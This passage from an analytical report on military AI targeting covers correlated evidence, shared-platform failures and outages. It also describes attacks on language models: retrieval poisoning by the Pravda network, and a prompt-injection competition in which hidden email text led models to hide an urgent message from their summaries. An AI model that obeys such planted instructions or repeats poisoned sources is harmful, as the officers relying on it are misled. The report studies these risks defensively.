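Usually nobody knows whether the enemy wrote the reports. Suppose the staff puts the chance that an enemy controls all three sources at 10%, in which case all three always report a launcher. Otherwise the sources are independent, and each reports a launcher half the time when there is one and a tenth of the time when there isn't. The three reports then multiply the odds by

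(0.9 × 0.5³ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1) ≈ 2.1,

which gives 19%. A one-in-ten suspicion brings the answer down from 93% to 19%. On the same assumptions, a single report would justify slightly more belief, 24%. Three honest but patchy sources rarely all notice the same launcher, whereas an enemy would make sure that they did. With more observant sources, three reports would count for more than one again.

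Real reports often overlap only partly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for measurements with equally large, normally distributed errors. If the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, then *k* measurements are worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Three position reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty map, are worth 1.5 independent reports. A hundred of them are worth just under two.

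When engineers don't know how correlated the reports are, they can use cautious rules that give the same result if a report is entered twice. These rules also discard some real evidence. So does counting each source only once, since a second report from a noisy source can add information.

### Language models and repeated reports

A language model that summarises ten reports also has to weigh them, but it may not apply any explicit rule. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models that had to judge claims from sets of news reports, some of which copied one another. Meta's Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's phi4 counted the reports and ignored a note that they shared a source. A table showing where each report came from worked better than an instruction for Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemini Flash, but phi4 ignored the table too. Llama 3.2 and phi4 also responded to the variety of outlets, so an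 enemy could gain by spreading one story across several websites.

Filtering out the copies first is difficult because a language model can reword them. In the same study, text-similarity software never detected an article that a model had rewritten. A better filter checked whether each report added new names or quotations. On real articles, it cut the share of reworded lies that the judge accepted from 67% to 14%. When the filter's misses were independent, the share fell only to 41%, because a single missed copy among ten is enough to make one source look like two.

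That filter recognised only 17% of reports that derived from a common source in the ordinary way, and an attacker can weaken it by inventing new details. It also does not help against liars who coordinate their stories without copying, so the enemy behind the reports about the farm could evade it by writing all three from scratch.

These are small or older models, and others may do better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most of the models it tested accounted for at least some kinds of shared origin. But the models also weighted a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the text authenticated the claim. A forger who puts a respected agency's name on a document may therefore influence the model as well as people.

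### Retrieval and the Pravda network

A language model can use documents that it never saw in training if another program finds them for it. This is called retrieval. The program first cuts the stored documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the closest matches. A common measure is

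similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|),

where *q* is the list for the question and *d* the list for a passage. The program then adds the best few passages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them.

The formula measures whether a passage is about the right subject, regardless of whether it is true. A forged note about the farm may rank above a genuine survey of the whole district because it matches the question more closely. Since the model receives only the few closest matches, enough forged notes can push the survey out. Hershkovitz notes that people used link farms and spam to skew search results long before language models existed.

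Retrieval reduces invented answers. The review of open-source intelligence research cites a retrieval system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that invented material in 4% of cases and had a citation accuracy of 96%. But an accurate citation can still lead to a forged document. The review warns that a check gives false assurance if it catches a model's accidental inventions but fails against deliberately crafted material.

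There is some evidence that planted pages reach chatbots. The Pravda network is a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. ExecutiveGov also reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, in follow-up research, found popular chatbots citing domains linked to the network. Hershkovitz writes that the network has also placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may copy it into training data or a retrieval system may find it. An analyst who checks a chatbot's answer against Wikipedia could be reading the same planted text.

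A chatbot might cite a propaganda site to rebut it, so a citation doesn't show that the chatbot treated the page as reliable. The finding also concerns public chatbots and doesn't establish that Pravda pages have reached any classified system. A classified retrieval system may search only documents that its operators have loaded. Pravda's claims could still get in if those operators collect public websites in bulk, or if an analyst copies a public chatbot's answer into a report. Even then, general propaganda about a war is very different from a false claim that a launcher is at a particular farm.

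### Instructions hidden in a document

Unlike a forged note, an indirect prompt injection needn't contain a false claim. If a hidden instruction made the model leave one report out of its summary, the reader would see an accurate account of the other reports and have no reason to look for the missing one.

The weakness comes from how a language model takes in text. It receives the operator's rules, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one long sequence of tokens, and it computes

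*p*(next token | rules, question, documents).

Every part of the sequence can influence the result. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to ignore commands in retrieved material. However, the model learns this as a tendency from examples, and unfamiliar wording can defeat it. A conventional database program, by contrast, can keep commands and data in separate channels so that it never runs a command typed into a data field.

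It would also be hard to make the model ignore everything that looks like a command, because users often want it to act on a document's contents, for instance by working through a checklist. Captured military papers are full of orders such as "Move the battery north before dawn," which the model has to report as valuable information about the enemy without treating them as requests. An injected instruction has the same grammatical form as these orders.

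Researchers have shown that such attacks can work on commercial products. ExecutiveGov mentions one experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account and another in which attackers took over a smart home system.

The largest set of numbers comes from a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants attacked 13 models in 41 invented scenarios, such as sorting email, reviewing code and approving bookings. Each participant controlled one piece of text that the model would read. An attack succeeded if the model took a specified harmful action and its final answer showed no trace of the attack. In one scenario, hidden text in a marketing email told the model to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

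Excluding duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and greater capability was only weakly associated with better resistance. Some approaches worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of "fundamental weaknesses in instruction following architectures".

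Even the lowest rate matters if an enemy can try often. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts at 0.5% would produce at least one success about 39% of the time, and ten attempts at 8.5% would do so about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because if a hidden instruction fails once, a close copy of it will probably fail too.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on this kind of attack, since the participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the preceding conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for, and saw how the model responded. An enemy that plants a document for a classified system to read would probably get no such feedback. On the other hand, the overall success rate counts every failed experiment. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. A patient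 attacker could likewise practise on a public model and send only the attempt that worked, although that attempt might not work on the military model.

The tasks were civilian, and a summary of enemy movements may offer an attacker different openings from an email inbox. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models are no longer the newest. The organisers have kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model from the company Reflection. Developers have added defences against injection, but skilled people still get past them.

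### The Chinese ship

The best-known case of a false AI-assisted report reaching an armed force was an error, and no one has reported that an enemy was involved. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that the report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

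The intelligence concerned the ship's cargo manifest and came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave it to a chatbot. According to Ynetnews' summary of CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says instead that the analyst gave the chatbot both kinds of information. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

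The military prepared to intercept the ship, four people told CNN. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and called it off, and the ship continued its voyage.

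All of CNN's sources are unnamed, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii responded to its questions. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official told CNN the difference might be small, because the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Officials said there was no single rule for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. Many people could make the same mistake. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million personnel used its GenAI.mil platform within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

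The report's format probably contributed to the error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as formatted like any other and says commanders treated it as accurate. Writing an intelligence report used to take an analyst time, so headings and careful phrasing were weak evidence that someone had done the analysis. A chatbot can add them in seconds to a guess or to a sound analysis. As in the farm example, a feature that is equally likely in true and false reports leaves the odds unchanged.

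The format can also hide how a claim developed. The analyst started with intelligence about a manifest. The chatbot inferred what the cargo was, and the second use of AI presented that inference as an official finding. An officer who received only the finished report would have had to retrace both steps to learn that its central claim was a chatbot's inference.

An enemy could have tried to start the same sequence by altering the manifest or planting something in the public sources, and the later steps might then have gone much as they did. But the incident doesn't show that an enemy could lead a chatbot to a particular wrong conclusion. It may matter that this conclusion was easy to believe in the middle of a war over Iran's nuclear programme. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* identifies the most dangerous false input as one that matches a wrong answer the model was already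 prone to give. Officers, too, are probably most vulnerable to false reports that match a wrong conclusion they already find plausible.

News coverage of the incident shows on a small scale how repeated reports can look like confirmation. At least eight outlets retold CNN's story, and some details changed. Israel National News attributes the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to the same source, while The Indian Express attributes them to two. TechRadar's headline refers to nuclear arms on board, although the report described components. Homeland Security Newswire writes that the components were supposedly going to Iran, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN didn't specify the ship's destination. Software that counted these articles as separate reports would treat the story as well confirmed and might list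 Iran as the destination.

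## One flaw shared by a whole force

When ten headquarters run the same recognition model, their agreement adds no evidence. If a picture of a disguised launcher fools the model at one headquarters, the same picture will fool it at the other nine. An officer who calls a neighbouring command for a second opinion may get the same model's answer again.

Errors also spread through other shared parts. A shared database gives every command the same entries, so an enemy needs to plant a false one only once. An identity system checks who each user is and controls what that person can see or change. An intruder who took it over could pose as a legitimate user at any headquarters, enter false targets and delete real ones. An update channel delivers new software and model versions. If an enemy tampered with an update, units would install it because it came from a trusted source.

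Accidental errors spread in the same ways. If a developer retrains a model badly, everyone who installs the new version gets worse results on the same day.

### What Maven's users share

CSIS lists the US Joint Staff, the combatant commands, parts of the intelligence community and NATO allies among the users of Maven Smart System. NATO's military headquarters announced the purchase of its own version in April 2025. Public sources identify several shared parts, but leave important gaps:

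| Part | What CSIS describes | What its explainer doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Palantir's software | How separate NATO's version is |
| Recognition models | Produced by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Which commands and allies run the same ones |
| Language model | Claude, through a Palantir layer called AIP | Whether NATO's version used it too |
| Data | 179 sources at Central Command in 2024 | How many of them other commands use |
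| Hosting, login and updates | Classified networks | How many separate copies exist, and whether one login system or update channel serves them all |

The last row matters a great deal because, if ten commands all use one copy of the platform, a single break-in may be enough to affect all of them. If each command runs its own copy, a flaw in the code still exists in all ten, but an intruder has to get into each network separately.

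Two of the tools CSIS describes could spread an error further. Maven Logic lets users build and release functions that rely on a language model, without writing code. A flaw in a popular function would affect everyone who used it. The other tool handles requests to share intelligence with allies and automatically sends approved products to partner networks. If a false report were approved, it could reach allies whose own systems had no flaw.

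Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said this year that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI and would never again depend on a single model. Adding language models would end the reliance on one shared model, but all of them would still run on Palantir's platform.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose ten units each have a model that misses a certain disguised vehicle with probability 0.1. If the models fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is

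0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001,

or once in ten billion cases. If all ten units run one model on the same picture, the chance is 0.1, or once in ten.

Whether the ten units run independent models or share one, on average one in ten misses the vehicle, so testing each unit separately would show no difference. But units that share a model either all find the vehicle or all miss it, whereas with independent models some other unit will almost certainly find what one has missed.

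Real systems usually fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model, which divides failures into those that strike one unit alone and those that strike every unit at once. If *q* is the chance that a unit fails, *β* the share of its failures that have a common cause and *n* the number of units, then

chance that all fail ≈ *βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.1, the common-cause term is 0.01. For ten units, the other term is 0.09¹⁰, or about three in a hundred billion, which is negligible. All ten units therefore miss the vehicle in about one case in a hundred, a hundred million times as often as if they failed independently.

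| Units | All miss, independent models | All miss, a tenth of failures shared | All miss, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

A second model helps a lot even when a tenth of the failures are shared, but going from three models to ten adds almost nothing, because extra models can't reduce the rate of shared failures.

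For the common-cause term to be as small as one in ten billion, no more than one failure in a billion could be shared, and nobody could confirm that by testing. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that at very low failure rates, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The figure of one in ten billion therefore comes from assuming independence and shouldn't appear in a safety case.

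The beta-factor model also assumes that failures occur by chance, but an enemy looks for the disguise that fools every unit and puts it on as many vehicles as possible. A *β* measured on ordinary pictures may therefore be far too low.

The figure for a single shared model is biased in the other direction because it assumes that all ten units examine the same picture. Units that photograph the vehicle from different angles may get different answers from the same model, whereas a false database entry is identical in every copy.

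### Programs written apart that fail together

Engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. The versions would run side by side, and the system would use the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a large test of this idea on a problem close to targeting. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile.

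Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and agreed not to discuss them. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

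A shared education doesn't seem to explain the common faults, because the ones Knight and Leveson had examined by then all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but not at the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of all the faults occurred in at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

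The experiment used students, short programs and a single problem, and Knight and Leveson don't claim that the result extends to every program. Supporters of the method criticized the work so strongly that the two published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result shows that a calculation that assumes programs fail independently will overstate the reliability gained by voting, but it doesn't show that voting is useless.

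*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Among pairs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs from the same tool the figure was 65%, so changing the tool helped only a little.

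Most of the shared failures came from the same geometry mistake. The specification required the programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They present this as strong evidence that the method is useful. Much of the improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single programs would average about 173 failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members had the same fault.

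### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers who study hiring and lending use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the reliance of many institutions on one model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled it mathematically in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each institution and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. The same could happen to a force if each command picks the most accurate model available. Each command would do well on its own measure, but the commands would lose the chance to catch one another's mistakes.

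Using different models may not restore that chance if the models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared pairs of language models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

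Whether two models came from the same company explained little of this agreement. After allowing for other features, a shared company raised agreement by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A buyer who used both models to guard against shared errors would have gained almost no protection.

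Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were probably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure error alone. Still, the simulation illustrates how every headquarters in a force might miss an unusually shaped launcher, even if the force had bought several different models.

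Raghavan has since questioned how well anyone can measure monoculture. The first experiment in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards, allowing for the difficulty of each question. If two models both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, their errors will overlap even if neither influences the other. After this adjustment, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some became slightly negative.

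Their second experiment suggests the opposite. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, the models looked unrelated, and the excess correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the analysis treats the questions it affects as hard. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it exists, and they can't tell which explanation fits the first result. An armed force that tested only the models it already used could likewise blame their shared failures on difficult pictures.

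The fix depends on why different models miss the same launcher. If they share training data, a model trained on other data should help. If the picture contains too little information for any model to detect the launcher, another supplier's model won't help, but a different kind of sensor might.

All these measurements concern language models answering exam questions, and recognition models may overlap more or less. The German camouflage experiment described earlier suggests that the overlap varies widely, since patterns designed against one detector hurt some related detectors far more than others.

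### Buying from several suppliers

A vote among several models can still be worth having. In the invented district, with 100 launchers and 9,900 other vehicles, a single model finds 90 launchers and raises 99 false alerts. Suppose the force buys three such models and accepts an alert only if at least two of them agree. The beta-factor model gives these results:

| Share of errors common to all three | Launchers found | False alerts | Precision |
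|---|---|---|---|
| All (one model under three names) | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Half | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| A tenth | 97 | 12 | 89% |
| None | 97 | 3 | 97% |

Even when the models share half their errors, the vote halves the number of false alerts. If the force instead accepted an alert from any one of three independent models, it would find nearly every launcher but would have to review almost 300 false alerts.

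These errors again happen by chance. An enemy would deliberately look for a disguise that fools at least two of the three models. Adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others, but such a disguise is harder to find when the three models are unlike each other.

The results of Kim and colleagues imply that hiring a second company doesn't guarantee a model that makes different mistakes. A buyer would need to know whether the models started from the same public base model, learned from the same pictures or used the same labelling contractor. A more direct check is to run the candidates on the same test pictures and count how often they fail on the same ones.

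That count can change which model is the better purchase. Suppose the force's current model misses 10 launchers out of 100. A strong second model also misses 10, including five of the same ones, so it finds the other five that the current model missed. A weaker model misses 20, but independently of the current model, so it finds about eight of the 10. The weaker model is therefore the better check on missed launchers, even though it would rank lower on average accuracy. Its false alerts would still be a drawback.

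A similar problem arises when one language model checks another's report. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The overrating was often especially large for models from the grader's own company.

### The Army's September 2025 memo

The best public evidence of weak security in a shared military platform concerns the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a different system from Maven. NGC2 is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through common data. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won about $100 million to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. The company boasted that it had the prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract,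 according to BNN Bloomberg (2025).

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo about an early version of the platform. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", he wrote, in a passage quoted by Reuters reporter Stone. He added that the Army couldn't verify that the software was secure, and advised treating the platform as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without detection.

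Each of these complaints concerns a part of the system that many users share. Weak access control would let one stolen account reach data far beyond what its owner's job requires. If nobody could see what users did, investigators couldn't work out afterwards which entries an intruder had changed. Software that the Army couldn't verify might carry a flaw or malicious code to every unit that ran it. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also complained of a rush to add capabilities without real oversight.

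The memo became public at the start of October. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the service had worked with the developer to triage and mitigate the flaws (Collins, 2025). Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". A Palantir spokesperson told Reuters, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform."

These statements don't necessarily contradict the memo. Chiulli rated the whole prototype, including other companies' applications that ran on it, while Palantir spoke only about its own product. The Army had found the problems itself, in a prototype, before wide deployment. Nobody has reported that an enemy exploited them. But the evidence that the Army fixed them comes mainly from the Army and its suppliers, who have an interest in the programme's success.

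Later accounts describe more checking. In August 2026 Army officials told reporters that security teams scan new software continuously and that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters service. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) also reports that Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences alongside its field tests over the past year and passed its findings to the developers.

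Meanwhile the Army has moved towards sharing a larger component across the force. It made a second, competing prototype award in September 2025, three days before Chiulli signed his memo. In June 2026 it chose Anduril, with Palantir, to lead the common data layer for the whole effort, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Army's budget proposal for 2027 includes $904 million to expand the system. Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale* quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll telling reporters that the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough", the opposite of the risk Chiulli had warned about.

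### Why shared parts attract attack

Chinese military writers describe modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, commanders, weapons and networks. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 RAND study, which draws on Chinese military publications, explains the method of fighting that follows from this view. Called "system destruction warfare", it aims to paralyse the enemy's system so that enemy forces can no longer work together, even if most of them survive.

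Engstrom groups the targets in this literature by their role in the system. An attacker can disrupt the flow of information, for example by jamming links. It can also strike essential functions such as command and reconnaissance, or the nodes that connect them. Or it can try to slow the enemy's cycle of finding, deciding, striking and assessing, so that each step comes too late. A shared targeting platform supports the information flow, the functions and their connections, and the cycle, so it is an obvious target for an attacker who thinks this way.

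The writings Engstrom studied deal with military systems in general, not Maven specifically, which spread through the American force mostly after his study appeared. They also describe doctrine, which doesn't prove that China could carry out such an attack.

Any enemy has a stronger incentive to attack a shared system, whether or not it follows Chinese doctrine. If ten commands have ten separate systems, an enemy that breaks into one affects a tenth of the force. If they share one system, a single break-in affects the whole force, so the enemy can justify spending up to ten times as much trying. It may also accept a longer wait or a smaller chance of success.

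An intruder inside a supplier may be able to reach all of that company's customers. The experts the Atlantic Council consulted for its report on NATO put espionage at suppliers' private laboratories among the four most likely hostile actions against military AI. The other three were blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, and damaging undersea cables.

### The case for a common platform

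Ten separate systems need ten security teams, and good security staff are scarce. A force that concentrates its best people and most of its money on one platform may defend that platform much better than it could defend ten. For example, an enemy might have a 30% chance of breaking into each of ten independent systems but only a 5% chance of breaking into a well-defended common one.

| | Ten separate systems | One common system |
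|---|---|---|
| Commands affected, on average | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 97% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 0.0006% | 5% |

The common platform does better on the first two measures and far worse on the third. Which measure matters most depends on the harm. If one corrupted headquarters is enough to bomb a school, the force should care about the chance that at least one is affected. If the force can survive losing a few headquarters but not all ten, it should worry about the last row. The table overstates the safety of the separate systems, because they would probably share some flaws. It also overstates the safety of the common platform if the enemy tries harder to corrupt a more valuable target.

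A common platform is also quicker to repair. When a unit discovers that a new paint pattern hides trucks, the developer can retrain one model and send it to everyone. With ten suppliers, nine of the models might keep missing the trucks until their suppliers each found and fixed the problem. A fast update channel also helps an attacker, but slowing it down would leave known flaws in place for longer.

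Separate systems have already caused problems too. They produce stale copies of data, like the outdated target list in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's example. CSIS cites an April 2025 report on the Pentagon's effort to connect its forces by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The auditors found duplicated work across the military departments, restrictive rules on data and little awareness of what others had learned from experiments. Commands that can't exchange data also can't correct one another's errors, so some of the protection that separate systems seem to offer isn't real.

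According to the Atlantic Council's March 2026 report, military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but the consequences change once a force depends on AI to see, decide and act. In the scenario the report calls most plausible, armed forces manage the dangers with disciplined cyber security and a reliable power supply. These are expert judgements based on interviews, desk research and a single workshop, not test results.

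History supports the claim, at least on shared failure. According to Fortune (2016), Pentagon testers warned in 2015 that security weaknesses in WIN-T, an Army battlefield network, put the whole defence network at risk because so many systems were connected to it. That risk did not depend on AI, and the beta-factor formula is the same for pumps, conventional programs and recognition models.

The claim fits less well for finding and repairing the flaw. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code and correct them. A model's tendency to miss striped trucks is spread across millions of parameters, and the code scans the Army describes wouldn't reveal it. Retraining may remove that weakness but introduce another, which the update channel would then deliver to every unit.

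The report ranks people as the most vulnerable element of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power last. People can also be a shared cause of failure. If every headquarters uses the same manual to train its analysts to trust the same confidence score, a second analyst adds less protection than an independent reviewer would.

To limit the damage, the Atlantic Council recommends that NATO keep secondary systems for passing information and rehearse their use, rather than make digital copies of all its existing procedures. A secondary system helps only if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. A backup radio network that took its target list from the corrupted database would distribute the same false entry, and one that checked passwords against the main platform's identity system would lock out its users at the same time.

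## Loss of data centres, links or a model supplier

Users notice at once when they are locked out of a targeting system, but they may never notice a false entry in it. A stopped system also can't put a school on a target list. But an outage can leave a staff without the tool that justified its small size. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 without it, then 20 people without it can do about 1% of that work, assuming the work divides evenly, so they will have to strike fewer targets or check them less carefully.

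Some failures do both kinds of damage. If one feed stops and the software gives no warning, the map keeps showing the launcher where it stood an hour ago.

### How outages add up

Suppose an officer asks Maven which launchers anyone has seen near a certain road today. The request depends on six things:

| Needed | What it does | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Runs the servers and the officer's terminal | A strike on a substation, generators out of fuel |
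| Computing | Runs the database and the models | A destroyed data centre, a faulty update |
| Network link | Carries the question out and the answer back | Jamming, a cut cable |
| Login | Confirms who the officer is | A failed identity server |
| Model | Produces the detection or the text | A refusal, an order to remove it |
| Supplier support | Fixes faults and provides new versions | Bankruptcy, a legal dispute |

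Today's request can succeed without supplier support, which matters over weeks and months. The other five all have to work at the same moment. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all five work is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95.

Each element is down for less than four days a year, but together their outages leave the officer without answers for about 18 days. If some outages overlap, as when a power cut also stops the servers, the total is a little lower.

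A backup data centre helps most when its failures are independent of the first centre's. A centre that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If a second centre is just as reliable and fails independently, both are down together for less than an hour a year. But if half of the first centre's downtime comes from events that also stop the second, both are down together for about 44 hours.

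These averages also don't reflect timing. A system that is down for 18 days a year has 95% availability whether the days are scattered or consecutive. An enemy would want them to be consecutive. Eighteen days is almost half of the 38-day campaign in which American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran.

### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organisations. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones of one or more data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running.

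In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused water damage (FOX LA, *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*). TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reports that nearly 60 AWS services went down. The outages also affected some banking operations.

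Fire crews cut both the mains supply and the generators, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). The generators could have kept the servers running through a grid failure, but they could not be used during a fire that made electricity a hazard.

When one of AWS's zones in Bahrain was damaged in March, the company advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most did. A second zone was disrupted in April, and the whole region became unavailable. *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, quotes the company as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Separate zones protect against accidents that strike one place at a time, but much less against an enemy who can attack all of them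 over a month.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore access to anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) adds that most customers of the lost Emirati zone had recovered elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still copy. For Bahrain, AWS said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring data that customers hadn't moved in time. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) described services in Bahrain and parts of the Emirates as still unavailable. AWS has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

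Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the American military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. TechTarget reports that Iran also cited a $1.2 billion contract under which Amazon and Google provide cloud services to Israel's government and military. Neither statement shows that the damaged buildings held military data.

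There is no public evidence that the strikes affected American targeting. Maven runs on classified networks, and nobody has publicly reported that any of its servers were in the damaged buildings. American forces also kept striking targets at a high rate through March, which makes a long, general stoppage unlikely. A short or local stoppage is possible, and the Pentagon would have good reason to keep it secret.

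The strikes have changed how companies and governments in the region build data centres. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive said his company was reluctant to disclose where its new sites were. He also said customers were interested in a "digital embassy", which lets a government move its data to another country while keeping control of it. The Emirates are considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country and putting parts of it underground. Dispersal would force an enemy to hit more places, but the sites could still share a power grid or a cable.

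The threat remains. In late October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and firms in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI or data companies "aiding invasions".

### Units cut off from remote models

An undamaged data centre is useless to a unit that can't reach it. Unlike the false navigation signals described earlier, which give a unit the wrong position, communications jamming stops the unit from sending a picture or receiving an answer.

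Jamming often slows a link before it breaks it. The most data a radio channel can carry without errors is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

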